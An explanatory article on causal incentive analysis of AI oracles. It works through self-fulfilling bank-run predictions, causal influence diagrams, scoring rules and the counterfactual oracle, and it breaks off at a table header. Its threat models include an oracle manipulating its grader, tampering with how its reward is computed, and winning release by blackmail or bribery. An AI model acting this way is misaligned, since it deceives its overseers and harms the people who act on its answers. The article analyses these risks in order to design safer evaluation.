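# Causal incentive analysis of counterfactual and randomly sampled evaluation

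## How an answer can influence its own score

Developers train many AI systems by scoring their outputs and adjusting the systems towards higher scores. Sometimes an output can affect the facts that determine its score, or the person who scores it, so a system can score well by changing the world instead of describing it. One proposed remedy is counterfactual evaluation, which scores a system only on answers that nobody reads. Another is randomly sampled evaluation, which scores only a random sample of the system's outputs. Causal incentive analysis is a way to check such a remedy before anyone builds it. An analyst draws the causes and effects in the setup as a graph, then uses the graph to work out which parts of the setup the system would benefit from influencing, and how.

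In an invented example, depositors at a bank trust an AI system that is asked whether the bank will fail within the week. It can answer only "fail" or "survive". If nobody reads an answer, the bank fails with probability 0.1. If people read "fail", many of them withdraw their money, and the probability rises to 0.95. Reading "survive" leaves the probability at 0.1. The system scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

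| Answer that people read | Chance that the bank fails | Average score of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "fail" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "survive" | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Answering "fail" scores 0.05 higher on average than answering "survive", but it will probably cause the failure of a bank that otherwise had a 90% chance of surviving. Anyone who checked the system's answers against events would find them right 95% of the time, more often than if it had answered "survive".

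The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a belief that starts out false and changes people's behaviour until it is true. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts the fictitious bank run he used to illustrate it. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022), a rumour that withdrawals will exceed what a bank can cope with can set off a real run, and in the worst case the bank collapses. Unlike a rumour, a scored answer is rewarded for coming true.

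*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the AI version, in which a respected question-answering system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors lose confidence, and the company goes under. The paper also describes the opposite effect. Someone asks for next week's price of a stock, people trade on the answer, and their trades make it wrong, although it would have been right if nobody had heard it. A system that maximises its score will avoid answers of the second kind and look for ones that stay true after people react to them.

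*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives a milder example, in which the answer is a number. Once the public has read a forecast of a fictional company's profit, the actual profit equals 70% of what it would have been without the forecast plus 60% of the forecast. If the company would have made 6, a forecast of 6 raises the profit to 7.8, so the forecast is too low. The forecast that comes exactly true is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. A system scored on the accuracy of forecasts the public reads therefore does best by forecasting 75% more than the company would otherwise have made, and comparing its forecasts with the actual profits will show no error.

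In the company model, only one forecast confirms itself. The bank model is worse in this respect because either answer is right at least 90% of the time once people read it. When answers are scored on accuracy, the choice between the two depends on a difference of 0.05, regardless of whether anyone wants to keep the bank.

### The facts and the judge

So far, the answer has influenced its score by changing what happens to the bank. An answer can also influence the evaluator, the person or machine that scores an output using the facts it concerns. Suppose the system adds a paragraph of reasons to its answer and a bank examiner grades both together. A persuasive or flattering paragraph may earn a high grade whatever happens to the bank. Machine evaluators have weaknesses too. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) point out that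 the reward has to be computed by a physical system, which is part of the world and which an agent might therefore modify. An agent could then gain more by changing how the reward is produced than by improving what the reward was supposed to measure.

Designers need to distinguish the two kinds of influence, because a fix for one may not address the other. Hiding the answer from depositors protects the bank, but it doesn't stop the answer from influencing an examiner who reads it in order to grade it. An incorruptible grader wouldn't protect the bank either, since "fail" scores higher in that example even though the grading is flawless.

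### Why confinement to answers is not enough

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Its appeal is that it does not move money or operate machinery. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

An answer can influence its own score because people act on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, for the sake of argument, a perfect "box" that lets nothing out except the oracle's replies. A sufficiently capable oracle might still get its controllers to give it more power, possibly through feigned benevolence, blackmail or bribery. In their model, at least one of the oracle's possible outputs eventually leads to its release, and release carries the highest possible reward, so a reward-maximising oracle picks that output. They acknowledge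 that nobody knows how easy it is to manipulate people through answers, but they assume the worst because a design that holds up against an arbitrarily clever oracle should also hold up against a weaker one.

The oracle in the bank example can give only two answers and has no plan to escape, yet it can still cause a bank to fail. Restricting what an oracle can say therefore does not necessarily make it safe. Alongside their main design, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose an oracle that must choose from a short list of harmless answers. Whether the bank will fail is the kind of question they concede is worst for this design, one where naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely.

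The two remedies change the scoring and leave the vocabulary alone. An episode is one round of question, answer and consequences. In the first remedy, a random draw decides whether an episode is scored. If it is, only an automatic scorer ever sees the answer (this hiding is called erasure). If it is not, people read and use the answer, and the reward is zero whatever happens next. In the second remedy, people evaluate a small random sample of the outputs and feed their evaluations back into training. The system cannot tell in advance which outputs will count. Random selection does not hide outputs by itself, so a sampled output may already have affected the world, and a person still judges it.

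### Where the proposals came from

The two ideas arose separately and for different reasons. Armstrong was worried about manipulation. In an undated post, *The germ of an idea*, he suggested that an oracle might not try to manipulate people through its answers if its designers could make it indifferent to whether anyone read them. His 2017 paper with O'Rourke turned this suggestion into a definite procedure and named it the "counterfactual oracle".

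Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, started from the scarcity of human attention. His Arbital page *Human in counterfactual loop* imagines a system that consults a person on a small random fraction of its decisions, for example 1 in 100,000. In every case it acts on its prediction of what the person would have told it. One person can then oversee a great many machines, and can spend hours on a decision that a machine made in seconds. A companion Arbital page, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, describes the scheme as ordinary machine learning, except that cases are chosen for human labelling after the system has already decided them. Christiano thought this was close to what practitioners would do anyway when they keep collecting training data from a system in use. Neither page is dated, but Kumar's (2016) profile, *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, records a $50,000 grant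 recommendation for a project called "Counterfactual Human Oversight", so the idea was in circulation by September 2016.

Both 2019 papers by Tom Everitt and his co-authors at DeepMind include causal diagrams of the counterfactual oracle. The incentives paper has one diagram for episodes in which people read the answer and another for episodes in which the answer earns a reward. The frameworks paper shows the actual world and an imagined one in a single diagram.

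Christiano's page never uses the words "counterfactual oracle", so the link between his proposal and Armstrong's was easy to miss. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explained that what Armstrong calls an erasure is the selection of an episode for training. This equivalence requires that the oracle's output have no causal influence on the label (the correct answer that the training process compares it with), which Wei Dai remarks people usually take for granted in supervised learning. The bank example violates this condition because the label is the fate of the bank, and depositors who have read the answer help to decide it.

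### The vocabulary of cause and effect

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, each running from a cause to something it directly affects. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable. The bank example needs three variables: the answer, the bank's fate, and the score. Arrows run from the answer to the bank's fate, from the bank's fate to the score, and from the answer to the score. A directed path follows the arrows forwards, and two such paths lead from the answer to the score. The direct path is harmless, because a score can't reward accuracy unless it depends on the answer. The path through the bank's fate is the one that makes a self-fulfilling prophecy possible.

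The graph contains no numbers. It becomes a model when we add, for each variable, the probabilities of its values given its direct causes. An arrow only allows for an effect, which those probabilities may make tiny or even zero. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim, because it rules out the effect whatever the probabilities are. When someone presents a diagram as evidence that a scheme is safe, the missing arrows are therefore the assumptions to scrutinize.

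An intervention changes a variable from outside and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Everitt and colleagues use a textbook graph in which burglars and small earthquakes set off an alarm, and the alarm prompts a call from the security company. Setting off the alarm by hand prompts the call but does not bring a burglar, because an intervention affects only what is downstream of it. An intervention can also replace a variable's probabilities without fixing its value. If a government guaranteed every deposit, and depositors believed it, the bank's chance of failure might stay at 0.1 even after they read "fail". The average score of "fail" would then drop from 0.95 to 0.1, and "survive" would be the system's best answer.

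A counterfactual concerns a particular case that has already happened. Suppose people read "fail" and the bank failed, and we want to know whether the same bank would have failed if nobody had read the answer. To work this out, we keep the background of the case fixed (the bank's loans, its reserves, how nervous its depositors were), change only whether the answer was read, and follow the consequences. Counterfactuals in this strict sense need more information than interventions do, because the example's two probabilities do not determine the probability that this bank would have failed anyway. That probability is 0.1/0.95, or about 10.5%, if every bank that would have failed with the answer unread also fails when people read "fail". It can be as low as 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, if some warnings prompt a rescue.

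The names of the two schemes are a little misleading, because the "counterfactual" situation does occasionally occur in both, when the draw selects an episode. As Christiano observes in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, a system that cannot foresee the coin flip therefore only has to predict what the person will say given that the coin came up heads.

An agent's policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible decision, given what the agent knows when it decides. An oracle that sees the bank's balance sheet may answer differently for different balance sheets. If the oracle sees nothing, its policy is just a probability *q* of answering "fail". Expected utility is the average total score under a policy, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For the oracle that sees nothing, it is 0.95*q* + 0.9(1 − *q*), or 0.9 + 0.05*q*. This is greatest at *q* = 1, so the optimal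 policy is to answer "fail" every time.

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a causal graph that also marks what the agent controls and what it is trying to increase. It has three types of node:

- A *decision node*, which Everitt and colleagues draw as a rectangle, stands for a choice of the agent. In the bank example this is the answer. Arrows into a decision node, usually dotted, show what the agent knows when it chooses.
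- A *utility node*, an octagon in the same paper and a diamond in some others, stands for something the agent maximises. Here it is the score.
- A *chance node*, a circle or rounded box, stands for everything else, such as the fate of the bank.

The model supplies probabilities only for chance and utility nodes. The decision node's probabilities come from the policy, so an analyst can compare different policies in the same model.

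The analyst chooses how many chance nodes to draw. The examiner's opinion of the oracle's reasoning can have its own node between the answer and the score, or it can be left implicit in an arrow from the answer to the score. Both diagrams may be accurate, but a diagram without a node for the examiner's opinion won't show an incentive to sway the examiner.

### What "incentive" means

In this literature, an incentive is a property of optimal behaviour under a stated objective. Saying that the oracle has an incentive to influence the bank's fate means that the best available policy gets part of its expected score from that influence. The precise version of this idea is the instrumental control incentive (ICI). The claim is about a graph, a set of probabilities and a scoring rule, and does not describe the goals of any particular piece of software. One can therefore make it before any oracle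 exists.

Even the utility may have no physical counterpart. In the frameworks paper, Everitt and colleagues call it "a kind of fiction" once training is over, because the system's parameters no longer change and it receives no reward. The system still acts as if it were maximising its training reward, so they think the incentive remains a good guide to its behaviour. They borrow this approach, the intentional stance, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and admit that it is less useful for systems of limited rationality, or for an agent that breaks or modifies itself into something less goal-directed.

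An oracle's actual behaviour can differ from the optimum. If it never answered "fail" about a sound bank during training, it had no chance to learn that this answer scores well, and it may go on answering "survive" for years. Its behaviour also depends on the training data. Suppose developers train an oracle only on records of banks whose fates were settled before it gave any answer. Its answers could not have changed the labels, and Everitt and colleagues expect such an oracle to keep acting as if its answers had no effect on events, even after people start to rely on them. It has no incentive to cause a run, but when it answers "fail" because a bank's balance sheet looks like those of banks that failed, depositors still run. The run is a side effect, meaning an effect the agent has no incentive to cause. Changing the scoring rule does not stop people from acting on the oracle's answers.

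## Drawing the diagram and finding the incentive

To check a scoring scheme with a causal influence diagram, an analyst takes six steps.

1. Choose the decision. This is one choice that the system makes at one moment, such as the oracle's answer.
2. Choose the utility. This has to be the quantity that training increases, even if the designers care about something else. The people who built the bank oracle may want to protect depositors, but its utility is still its score for accuracy.
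3. List the variables that the system should not be steering, such as the fate of the bank. An analyst who writes the list before drawing anything is less likely to leave one of them out.
4. Draw the causal arrows. For each pair of variables, ask whether changing one from outside could change the other while everything else in the diagram stays fixed. If the answer is "possibly", draw the arrow.
5. Trace every directed path from the decision to the utility.
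6. Mark each variable on the list that lies on one of these paths.

If the diagram is right, the system can have an instrumental control incentive only on marked variables.

### The diagram of an ordinary oracle

People read an ordinary oracle's answers, and the same answers earn a score. Everitt and colleagues draw this setup with four nodes: the query, the answer, the state of the world and the reward. An arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world because people read the answer. The reward depends on the other three nodes, so an arrow runs from each of them to the reward.

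"The state of the world" is broad, so for the bank it helps to split it into the bank's finances before the oracle answers, the depositors' withdrawals, whether the bank survives, and the jobs of its staff. The answer affects the withdrawals. The withdrawals and the finances affect whether the bank survives, which affects the jobs. The oracle sees the question before it answers, and the score depends on the question, the answer and whether the bank survives.

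As in the three-variable graph, two directed paths lead from the answer to the score, but the indirect one now passes through the withdrawals before reaching the bank's fate.

| Variable | Can the answer affect it? | Can it affect the score? | Possible control incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | no | yes | no |
| Bank's earlier finances | no | yes | no |
| Withdrawals | yes | yes | yes |
| Bank's fate | yes | yes | yes |
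| Jobs of the bank's staff | yes | no | no |

The last row needs care, because if the oracle brings down the bank to improve its own score, the staff still lose their jobs as a side effect. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, warn that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. An analyst should therefore also check what lies downstream of the marked variables.

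### Value of control

Decision analysts have long had a measure of how useful it would be to influence something. Everitt and colleagues quote Ross Shachter and David Heckerman's description of this "value of control": it is the most that a decision maker should pay a hypothetical wizard to control an uncertain variable. In the notation of *Agent Incentives* (2021), the main statement of the current theory, a variable X has positive value of control if

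$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] < \max_{\pi,\, g} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_g]$$

Here π is the agent's policy, U is its total utility, and g is a new rule for X, which may use the same direct causes as the old rule. The utility when g replaces the old rule is U_g. The left side is the best the agent can do under the old rule, and the right side is the best it could do if it could also rewrite the rule for X.

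For the bank's fate, the left side is 0.95, the expected score of answering "fail". A wizard could make the bank's fate agree with whatever the oracle answers, so the right side is 1. The value of control is the difference, 0.05.

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues said that an agent has an "intervention incentive" on any variable with positive value of control. To test for one, they deleted the information arrows that cannot help the agent decide, then looked for a directed path from the variable to the utility. The path may pass through the decision. In their running example, a system recommends how many calories a person should eat, using a step counter as evidence of physical activity. Better step-counter firmware would improve the recommendations, so the system has an intervention incentive on the firmware.

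This notion applies whether or not the agent can influence the variable. An oracle's answer can't change the finances a bank had before the oracle gave it. Yet the oracle would benefit if an outside intervention made those finances hopeless, because "fail" would then be certain to be right. Carey and colleagues give the example of a chess program, which always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it can't cause this. They concluded that intervention incentives overstate the incentives that shape an agent's behaviour.

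Everitt and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. Their 2019 paper tells analysts to check separately whether a variable lies downstream of the decision, since we may wish gravity were weaker but can't do much about it. The instrumental control incentive combines the two checks in one definition.

Value of control still helps identify the assumptions that matter most. If a variable has positive value of control but the diagram shows no path to it from the decision, an agent that discovered such a path would have a reason to use it. For example, Everitt and colleagues point out that a player can make *Super Mario World* run arbitrary code by choosing the right sequence of moves. A diagram of the game would probably omit this route to a high score.

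### The instrumental control incentive

*Agent Incentives* describes an instrumental control incentive (ICI) as showing whether an agent can influence its utility *via* a particular variable. The precise definition requires a slightly richer model, a structural causal influence model, in which all randomness comes from background variables. Every other variable, except the decision, is a fixed function of its direct causes and its own background variable.

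In the three-variable version of the bank example, the background of the bank's fate can be a whole number from 1 to 100, with each number equally likely. It stands for everything about the bank and its depositors that the diagram leaves out. If people read "survive", the bank fails when the number is 10 or less. If they read "fail", it fails when the number is 95 or less. These rules reproduce the failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.95.

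Now write X_d for the value that X would take if the decision were d and the background stayed the same. The expression $U_{X_d}$ is a nested counterfactual, which puts one "what if" inside another. It is the utility the agent would get if it made its actual decision but X behaved as though the decision had been d. Any arrow that bypasses X still carries the effect of the actual decision. The agent has an ICI on X in a given decision context if, for every optimal policy π*, there is some alternative decision d for which

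$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa_D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa_D]$$

The symbol pa_D stands for the decision context, or what the agent knows when it decides. Carey and colleagues used the same comparison in 2020 under the shorter name "control incentive". The condition must hold for every optimal policy because an agent that can do equally well without using X does not need to influence it.

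For the bank oracle, which receives no information before it answers, the only optimal policy is to answer "fail", which scores 0.95 on average. If the oracle still answers "fail" but the bank's fate evolves as though people had read "survive", the bank fails only when the background number is 10 or less. "Fail" is then right in 10 cases out of 100, for an average score of 0.1. Because the two scores differ, the oracle has an ICI on the bank's fate.

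The difference of 0.85 is the part of the score for "fail" that depends on the bank responding to that answer. If the bank had ignored it, "fail" would have been a very poor prediction. The oracle gains much less, only 0.05, by answering "fail" instead of "survive".

This calculation averages over all cases, so the score is 0.1 whichever ten numbers make the bank fail after "survive". The score doesn't depend on whether a particular bank that failed would have failed anyway.

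### Why following the arrows is enough

*Agent Incentives* proves that a single-decision diagram admits an ICI on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one set of rules and probabilities compatible with the diagram produces the incentive.

To prove that a missing path rules out the incentive, suppose that no directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. Then either no directed path runs from the decision to X or none runs from X to the utility, because two such paths would join at X to form the full path.

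Suppose the missing half is the one from the decision to X. The decision then has no effect on X, so X takes the same value whatever d is. Replacing X by X_d therefore leaves the utility unchanged.

Suppose instead that the missing half is the one from X to the utility. Replacing X by X_d may change X, but this doesn't affect the utility. The two expectations in the definition are again equal, so there is no ICI.

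This argument holds whatever the probabilities and the strengths of the effects are, and whether or not the policy is optimal. A designer who is sure of the diagram can therefore rule out an ICI without measuring how nervous depositors are.

For the other direction, Carey and colleagues construct a model in which the incentive is present. Every variable can be 0 or 1. Along the path, each variable after the decision copies the one before it, and every variable off the path is fixed at 0. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X took the value it would have had under a decision of 0, the utility would be 0. Such a model exists for any diagram that contains the path, so no test based on the diagram alone could rule out the incentive.

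### What a path leaves undecided

A path in the diagram means that an ICI is possible, but whether one is present, and whether it does any harm, depends on numbers that the diagram does not contain. Suppose we vary the probability of failure after people read "fail" and keep everything else in the bank example the same.

| Chance of failure after people read "fail" | Best answer | Its score | Its score if the bank responded to the other answer | ICI on the bank's fate? | Chance that the bank fails |
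|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | "survive" | 0.9 | 0.9 | no | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | "survive" | 0.9 | 0.5 | yes | 0.1 |
| 0.89 | "survive" | 0.9 | 0.11 | yes | 0.1 |
| 0.95 | "fail" | 0.95 | 0.1 | yes | 0.95 |

All four rows have the same diagram. In the top row, where the deposit guarantee is trusted, the answer has no effect on the bank's fate despite the arrow between them, so there is no ICI.

In the two middle rows, the oracle has an ICI but does no damage. It answers "survive", and the bank is as safe as if nobody had asked. The oracle has the incentive because "survive" would score worse if the bank behaved as though people had read "fail". Testing for an ICI means comparing the agent's decision with its other possible decisions, which can give a different result from a comparison with a world in which nobody reads the answer.

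The harm begins when the chance of failure after "fail" rises above 0.9, and the diagram does not show this threshold. Value of control is an even worse guide, because it is 0.1 in the first three rows and falls to 0.05 in the last, where the oracle destroys the bank.

Because the definition uses ≠, an agent can also have an ICI on a variable when its influence on that variable lowers the agent's score. Suppose that reading "survive" makes a bank's managers careless, so that the bank fails with probability 0.3, while reading "fail" prompts a rescue and lowers the probability to 0.1. The oracle's best answer is "survive", which scores 0.7. If the bank behaved as though people had read "fail", the same answer would score 0.9. These scores differ, so the oracle has an ICI on the bank's fate.

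*Agent Incentives* acknowledges that the criterion does not show the relative strength of incentives. A designer comparing two schemes with the same marked variables will need estimates of the probabilities.

Still, it is unwise to count on a path carrying no incentive. In the bank example, the incentive disappears only if the chance of failure after "fail" is exactly 0.1. Christopher Meek showed in 1995 that when a graph allows two variables to be statistically dependent, they are dependent under almost all probability distributions. Everitt and colleagues cited this result and thought it could probably be adapted to incentives.

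### Errors in the drawing

An unnecessary arrow can suggest an incentive that doesn't exist, which wastes some of the designer's time, but a missing arrow can hide a real incentive. Suppose an analyst forgets that people read the answer and omits the arrow from the answer to the withdrawals. The only path left is the direct one from the answer to the score. The analyst would then conclude that the oracle has no incentive to influence the bank's fate, when in fact it will bring the bank down. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* gives another case in which an omitted arrow leads to the wrong conclusion.

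Past data may not reveal the mistake. If developers tested the oracle for a year before publishing any of its answers, their records would show banks failing for reasons unrelated to them, and leaving out the arrow would seem justified. Everitt, Fox and colleagues report in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model. The analyst needs to know what would happen if the answer changed, which a correlation may not show.

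When the causal structure is uncertain, Everitt and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis for several possible structures, which is feasible because each analysis is quick. For the bank, that could mean drawing one diagram in which only the regulator sees the answer and another in which it leaks to depositors. If the bank's fate is marked only in the second diagram, the conclusion depends on whether the regulator can keep the answer confidential.

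Merging variables in the diagram can exaggerate what an agent may want to influence. If an analyst combines the bank's earlier finances and its later fate into a single node called "the bank", that node lies on a path from the answer to the score, and the diagram no longer shows that the oracle cannot affect the earlier finances. Leaving a variable out can hide how the agent exerts its influence. Without a node for withdrawals, the diagram would still flag the bank's fate but would not show that the oracle affects it through depositors.

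Some situations seem to need arrows in both directions. For example, withdrawals make depositors nervous, and nervous depositors withdraw more money. A causal influence diagram cannot contain such a loop, so the analyst has to split the variables by date. Monday's withdrawals then affect depositors' mood that evening, which affects Tuesday's withdrawals.

The arrows are also fixed, so they are awkward for a scheme where a coin flip determines whether anyone reads the answer. The method assumes that the agent reasons about the causal effects of its possible decisions and chooses the best decision.

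### When the system will decide again

The criterion applies to a single decision, but a working oracle answers many questions. To analyse an early decision, *Agent Incentives* imputes policies to the later ones, meaning it assumes how the agent will behave at those points. This turns the later decisions into ordinary chance nodes.

The result can reverse depending on which policy the analyst assumes. Suppose an oracle answers questions about the same bank on Monday and Tuesday, and only Tuesday's answer earns a score. A warning on Monday can start a run that makes the bank fail later in the week. Monday's warning therefore raises the score if the analyst assumes the oracle will answer "fail" on Tuesday, but lowers it if the assumed answer is "survive". When analyzing Monday's answer, the analyst should therefore state what they assume about Tuesday's, and preferably try more than one assumption.

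For diagrams with several decisions, theory has progressed further on what an agent benefits from knowing than on what it benefits from controlling. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt) gives the first complete graphical test for the value of information in such diagrams. The test covers only information, so it does not replace the path test for control.

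A footnote in *Agent Incentives* points to PyCID, a Python library for causal influence diagrams. Software helps when a diagram has too many paths to trace reliably by eye, but it can't detect arrows the analyst forgot to draw.

Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), includes a longer version of the theory as a chapter titled *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*. Carey wrote the chapter with Eric Langlois, Chris van Merwijk, Shane Legg and Everitt, and it was under review at a journal in June 2024. It adds definitions of intent and of "impact incentives", which cover an agent's influence on a variable whether or not that influence helps it gain utility. The thesis contains no experiments with AI systems. The path criterion has a mathematical proof, but how well it predicts a trained system's behaviour is a separate, empirical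 question.

### Breaking a path

In an example from Carey and colleagues, a social media algorithm chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts influence users' opinions, which influence what they click on. The opinions lie on a path from the decision to the utility, so the algorithm may have an incentive to change them. It might, for instance, benefit from making users more emotional if that made their clicks easier to predict. Once an analyst has found an unwanted path like this, a designer can try to break it on either side of the protected variable, which here is users' opinions.

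Carey and colleagues doubted they could stop posts from influencing opinions, so they changed the utility instead. Their redesigned algorithm is rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original opinions. Posts can still change users' opinions, but the diagram no longer has a path from those changed opinions to the reward.

The redesign works only if the predictions leave out the effect of changed opinions. A model trained on the clicks of people who had scrolled through hundreds of the algorithm's posts could reintroduce that effect. Carey and colleagues suggest training the model on users who each saw a single post, or using a model that treats posts as independent of one another.

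## Scoring only the answers nobody reads

The redesigned recommendation algorithm always breaks the unwanted path in the same place, between users' opinions and the reward. The counterfactual oracle uses a coin flip to decide where to break it, either preventing the answer from affecting the bank or preventing it from earning a score.

### The procedure

Armstrong and O'Rourke start from an oracle that its designers always switch off before anyone reads the answer. This oracle has no incentive to manipulate its readers or to answer correctly, so they consider it useless. They propose scoring it occasionally, in episodes where nobody reads its answer.

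1. Someone asks a question that an automatic scorer will later be able to check, such as whether a bank will fail within the week.
2. A biased coin selects the episode for scoring with probability *p*. The oracle doesn't see the result.
3. The oracle answers.
4. If the coin selected the episode, the answer goes only to the automatic scorer. The scorer waits until the week is over, looks up what happened to the bank, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. No person ever reads the answer.
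5. If the coin did not select the episode, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer and act on it.

In step 5, the episode ends before anyone reads the answer, so an oracle that persuaded its readers to release it would earn no reward for doing so.

Step 4 limits what people can usefully ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has an incentive to answer well only if someone tries the treatment whenever the coin selects the episode for scoring, because otherwise the scorer has no result to compare with the answer. People read only the unscored answers, but the quality of those answers depends on how well the scorer evaluates the others.

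Erasure also leaves some questions unanswered. With *p* = 0.01, this happens to one question in a hundred, and it takes 50,000 questions on average to produce 500 scored answers. A larger *p* gives the oracle more feedback but leaves more people without an answer. Asking several questions in one episode helps, and Armstrong and O'Rourke allow this by adding up the scores.

### Scoring rules that reward honesty

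The automatic scorer needs a rule under which an honest answer is the best one. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definitions. A scoring rule is *proper* if, given the probabilities a forecaster believes the outcomes have, no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score.

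Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Suppose an oracle believes that the bank will survive with probability 0.9, and its score is the probability it gave to whatever happened. Reporting 0.9 gives an average score of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, but reporting 1 gives 0.9, so the oracle scores better by exaggerating. The Brier score corrects this by penalising the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the bank survives and 0 if it fails. The average penalty is then 0.09 for the honest report and 0.1 for the exaggerated one.

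The bank example uses a cruder rule, which Gneiting and Raftery call the zero-one score and classify as proper but not strictly proper. It depends only on which outcome the forecaster considers more likely, so an oracle that believes 0.9 would score the same by reporting 0.6. The rule works for choosing between "fail" and "survive", but it can't elicit a probability.

For questions with a numerical answer, such as a company's profit, Armstrong and O'Rourke use a family of rules. Let F be the true value, o the oracle's output, and g any smooth function whose graph curves upwards everywhere. The score is

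$$S_g(F,o) = g(o) + (F-o)\,g'(o)$$

If F has mean m, the expected score is g(o) + (m − o)g′(o), which is the height at m of the tangent to the graph of g at o. Because the graph curves upwards, it lies above each of its tangents except where they touch. The expected score therefore can't exceed g(m), and the oracle reaches g(m) only by answering m.

If g(o) = o², the score equals F² − (F − o)². As long as the oracle can't affect F, maximising this score is the same as minimising the squared error. According to *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that the rules that reward reporting the mean are those built from convex functions in this way, so designing such a rule amounts to choosing g.

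### What goes wrong when people read the forecast

The definition of a proper scoring rule holds the forecaster's beliefs fixed while comparing possible reports. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, note that John McCarthy stated the underlying assumption in 1956: neither the forecaster nor the person who pays for the forecast can influence the event.

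For example, the company whose profit would be 6 if nobody read the forecast makes 4.2 + 0.6o if the public reads a forecast of o. If the oracle is scored on squared error alone, its best forecast is 10.5, which is self-confirming. If its score also includes the F² term, the total is 8.4o + 0.2o², which grows without limit as o increases, so the best forecast is the highest number the oracle can express. The best forecast under both rules is 6 when nobody reads it, but the rules give different results when people do, because the oracle can then influence F².

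Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a bank run. If it publishes *r*, the actual probability becomes *r* − 1.5(*r* − 0.1)(*r* − 0.6)(*r* − 0.9). The actual probability therefore equals the published one only at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the quadratic score, a rescaled Brier score in which higher is better, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 each score 0.82. A forecast of 1 scores 0.892, more than any other forecast, even though the actual probability is then only 0.946. The highest-scoring forecast is therefore inaccurate and makes a run very likely.

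Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this kind of inaccuracy is typical. Under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the highest expected score almost never matches the probabilities it brings about, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. In their simulations of a toy setting, errors of more than 5–10% were common. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a class of rules that discourages it in a model that includes audits.

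Boeken and colleagues explore another approach, asking for conditional forecasts, such as how likely the bank is to fail at each possible level of withdrawals. If publishing the forecast affects the bank only through withdrawals, it doesn't change the right answer for any given level. But they prove that ordinary proper rules still fail in general. In the bank's case, the forecast can influence which level of withdrawals occurs, so an oracle could steer depositors towards a level at which it is easy to predict whether the bank will fail.

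A counterfactual oracle's forecast is also conditional, in this case on nobody reading the answer. But a coin flip determines whether anyone reads it, and the oracle's choice of answer can't affect the flip. Erasing the answer restores the assumption that the scoring rule depends on, without changing the rule.

### Why the best answer ignores its readers

Let E be the event that the coin selects the episode and the answer is erased. Let I_E be 1 if this happens and 0 otherwise. The oracle's reward is I_E × S(F, o), where S is a proper rule. For any output o, its expected value is

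$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid o] = p\,\mathbb{E}[S(F,o) \mid E,o] + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p\,\mathbb{E}[S(F,o) \mid E]$$

The first equality holds because the coin selects the episode with probability *p* whatever the oracle answers. The second holds because an answer that nobody reads can't affect F, so conditioning on the answer adds nothing once we know that E has occurred. This leaves an ordinary forecasting problem multiplied by a positive constant, which doesn't change which answer is best. With a rule such as S_g, the oracle should therefore answer with 𝔼(F | E), the mean of F given that nobody reads its answer.

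The derivation does not depend on how intelligent the oracle is. A more intelligent oracle may estimate 𝔼(F | E) more accurately, but it gets no extra reward for a persuasive answer. This conclusion depends on the two equalities, so a leaked answer or an influence on the coin would undermine it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also show how to get both a prediction and a probability. The oracle names an outcome and gives its probability, and the scorer applies S_g to that outcome, using a function g that both increases and curves upwards. If g(o) = o² and the true probability of "survive" is 0.9, naming "survive" with that probability has an expected score of 0.81 in a scored episode, while naming "fail" with a probability of 0.1 has an expected score of 0.01. The oracle does best by naming the more likely outcome and giving its true probability.

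Of the original bank oracle's two possible answers, "survive" earns 0.9*p* on average and "fail" earns 0.1*p*. "Survive" is therefore better for any positive *p*, whether the coin selects half of the episodes or one in a million. A comparison with three other designs shows that the scheme needs both of its parts to achieve this.

| Design | Average score of "fail" | Average score of "survive" | Best answer |
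|---|---|---|---|
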